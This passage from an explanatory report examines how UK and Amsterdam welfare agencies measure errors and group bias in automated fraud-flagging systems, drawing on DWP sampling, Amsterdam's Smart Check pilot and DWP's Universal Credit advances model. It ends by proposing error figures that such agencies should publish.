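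The agency should draw a separate sample of people who never replied. The results can be useful even if some cases are impossible to settle. Suppose reviewers take 400 of these cases, settle 300 and find that 165 of those people were eligible. The eligible share of the sample is then about 41% if all 100 unsettled people were ineligible, and about 66% if they were all eligible. An agency that treats silence as an admission would have to explain why at least 165 of the 400 people were eligible.

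Checking unflagged cases takes larger samples. The same agency misses 400 ineligible people among the 93,500 it doesn't flag. A check of 1,000 would find about four of them, which would be consistent with a true total between roughly 100 and 960. The agency would also have to question nearly 1,000 people who had done nothing wrong, so it should keep paying them during the check and compensate them for their time.

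Running a system without acting on its flags avoids that burden if reviewers can use existing records. But the measured error rate depends on the test cases, and it varied widely for the same AI-agent monitor. A live pilot is more realistic, unless the agency later changes the process, as HMRC did when it dropped the early payroll check.

Errors need to be counted by group because the same rule can wrongly flag one group far more often than another. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 facts about each person and flags anyone with at least 15 that look suspicious. If each fact about an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of looking suspicious, the system would flag about 226 of every million innocent people. If an agency checked twice as many facts about benefit claimants but kept the limit at 15, it would flag about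 83,000 of every million innocent claimants, assuming each fact looks suspicious independently of the others.

### Random checks of benefit payments

DWP has long used random samples to measure wrong payments. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), benefits that DWP has sampled made up 91% of its benefit spending in 2025–26. From these checks, DWP estimates that it overpaid 3.2% of its total benefit spending, or £9.9 billion.

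Sampling also helped DWP measure its own decade-long mistake. Carer's allowance goes to people who look after someone, and they lose all of it if they earn more than a set limit. From 2015, DWP's guidance gave staff too little freedom to average fluctuating earnings. An independent review by Liz Sayce exposed the error. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), DWP's most senior official, Peter Schofield, told MPs that about 26,000 people were affected, an estimate based on a sample of cases. The sample couldn't identify them all, so staff would have to search up to 200,000 cases, which could take two years.

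The usefulness of a random sample depends on the categories that reviewers use. The National Audit Office has argued since 2018–19 that DWP wrongly blames claimants for some errors about income from other benefits, because DWP already has records of that income. Failure to take that income into account led to £62 million of overpayments in 2025–26. DWP's fraud and error figures also leave out £3.7 billion that people did not receive because of their own mistakes. Because DWP samples people who are receiving benefits, the sampling isn't designed to find people it wrongly refused or cut off.

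Random samples can also test whether targeting works. DWP's Targeted Case Review looks for errors in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, mostly using rules to pick out riskier claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that these reviews found errors in 20% of cases in 2024–25, against 24% in DWP's random sample. DWP replied that the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the targeted reviews look for large ones. In December 2025 an official told the Public Accounts Committee that the targeted rate had risen to about 28%.

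That explanation is plausible, but DWP could settle it by counting only errors above the same amount in both exercises. It completed 924,000 targeted reviews in 2024–25, so roughly 740,000 people went through a review that found nothing to correct. They had two weeks to send evidence, and DWP could suspend their payments if they missed the deadline.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam combined several of these methods to test Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is the fullest account. The journalists examined the model's code, and the city ran their tests on its confidential data.

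The city designed the model with unusual care. The model used 15 pieces of information about each application, none of which explicitly recorded gender, ethnicity or other protected characteristics, and staff could see how it reached a score. A flag sent the application to an investigator rather than rejecting it. The investigator could demand bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

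The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

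These comparisons use the city's preferred measure, the share of all people in a group who were wrongly flagged. The city chose it to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other measures give different results for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
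| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

An innocent non-Dutch applicant was much more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch one, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. As in the COMPAS dispute, the city couldn't equalise every measure at once.

To reduce the bias, Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted when it trained the model. Among applications that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse among applications that hadn't. On the test data, this nearly eliminated the gap between the two groups, though it widened one between full-time parents and other applicants. The city told residents in its public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost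 every sensitive characteristic. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, believed the early results had vindicated the approach, according to the Pulitzer Center.

From June to August 2023 the model screened every new application, and its flags led to real investigations. The bias mostly reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, but investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November the city announced it would shelve the system.

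The model probably flagged too many people because the city trained it on past investigations, more than half of which it had labelled as justified, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for ordinary applications and that raising it would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Three months of applications may have been too few to measure every gap precisely, and the city had no caseworkers' decisions from the same period for comparison, because the model had replaced them completely. Randomly assigning half the applications to caseworkers would have provided that comparison.

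Which flags counted as "wrong" also depended on investigators' judgement, which the city admitted was subjective. Still, the city learned within months that its corrected model didn't work, without waiting for applicants to complain. It was able to stop using the model because it had decided beforehand what to measure.

### DWP's fairness analyses

Since May 2022, DWP has used a model to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans that cover living costs until a new claimant's first payment. If the score is above a threshold, DWP pauses the loan until a caseworker has checked the request, and the claimant may have to find more evidence. Caseworkers also receive a random selection of low-risk requests and don't see the scores, so they can't assume that any given claimant is a suspect.

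DWP was slow to publish how the model treats different groups. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The charity Public Law Project obtained that analysis through a freedom of information request. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the first assessment it chose to publish, covers the year to March 2025. A value of 2 in the table means twice the rate in the comparison group.

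| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

DWP accepted that the model wasn't working as well as it should for older people and non-UK nationals, and promised to retrain it. But it had only "minimal concerns" about unfairness, mainly because a person makes every decision and genuine requests face little delay. Flags on UK and non-UK nationals were right about equally often. If the share of flags that are wrong is the same for both groups, non-UK nationals still get 2.27 times as many wrong flags per request. Amsterdam retrained its model because of ratios of 1.3 and almost 2 on the same measure.

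DWP's test can also miss large disparities. It measures how likely a group is to be flagged and how likely those flags are to be right, each as a ratio to a comparison group. The group passes if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. Couples passed, even though they were flagged almost as often as single people and the flags on couples were right only a quarter as often.

The assessment doesn't give the share of flags that are wrong, but as a rough guess, most of them probably are. DWP found the model 2.9 times as good at identifying fraud as a random sample, so for most flags to be right, caseworkers would have had to reject more than 17% of the requests in that sample. DWP estimates that fraud and error make up at most £60 million of the £800 million in advances, or 7.5%, though that estimate covers loans already paid, and fraud among all requests could be higher.

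This might be acceptable, because a wrong flag usually does little harm. Half of the flagged requests that caseworkers approved were paid at most about a day later than an unflagged one. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025) reported that the model had led to about 7,000 rejections in three years and saved less than £5 million. If four in five flags were wrong, the model would also have delayed about 28,000 genuine requests.

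However, DWP counts every flag that ends in a refusal as correct. If a genuine claimant can't find the evidence and is refused, the mistake improves the model's score. Schofield also acknowledged that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances. To find out how many refusals were mistaken, DWP could fully investigate a random sample of them, phoning people who hadn't replied. Appeals won't provide this figure, since a transparency record also called *Universal Credit Advances Model* says there is no separate appeal process for decisions that began with the model.

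The analysis also covers only age, one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, because too few flagged claimants had answered DWP's optional questions about the others. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports Amnesty International's objection that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. DWP could ask a random sample of flagged and unflagged people for this information after deciding their requests, when they would have less reason to fear that their answers might count against them.

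### What officials and watchdogs concluded

Neil Couling, the DWP official in charge of fraud, told the Public Accounts Committee that critics had misunderstood the analysis. He said fraudsters pretend to belong to groups that receive more money, such as disabled people, so a model that finds fraudsters will seem to target those groups. He had therefore renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness assessment". His argument could explain why a group gets more flags. But if fraudsters were posing as older people, flags on older people should have been right more often, and they were right less often. Couling attributed those flags to pensioners, who can usually claim only if their partner is younger, but that doesn't easily explain the extra flags on people aged 45 to 54.

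In August 2026 the IMA, which protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that classified information from DWP had satisfied the IMA that nationality wasn't a risk factor in the model. But a model that doesn't use nationality can still flag foreigners more often, as Amsterdam's did, if it uses other information that differs between foreigners and everyone else.

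In February 2026, the Public Accounts Committee published *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2026). *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the committee wanted DWP to do more about its own staff's mistakes. The committee also called for annual figures on how often DWP uses its new powers over bank accounts and what results they produce, according to FinTech Global's *The UK’s PAC warns over DWP’s sweeping bank account powers*. DWP was due to publish a new assessment of the advances model in 2026, and its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) updated the committee on it in July.

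### What a flagger should publish

DWP withholds much of its information about the model, including how often it uses it, because fraudsters might benefit. But as Cofone and Strandburg argue, publishing error rates doesn't help cheats. A flagger should report at least four figures every year:

- The share of flags that are wrong, estimated from a random sample and broken down by group and by whether the person replied. Cases that reviewers couldn't settle should appear separately.
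- The time from the start of a hold to its reversal, for the typical person and for the slowest tenth. A median of one day could conceal some people who waited a month.
- The share of cases closed without a reply, with undelivered letters counted separately.
- Compensation per wrong flag, which means dividing the total paid by all the wrong flags, including those nobody appealed. HMRC's £3,200 comes to about 23p for each of the 14,156 eligible families whose child benefit it suspended in the first rollout.

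A flagger could still make these figures look misleadingly good. It could leave difficult cases open to keep them out of the reversal times, or re-check only the flags it was confident about. An outside auditor should therefore draw the sample of flags to re-check, and the flagger should report how many cases remain open and how long they have been open.
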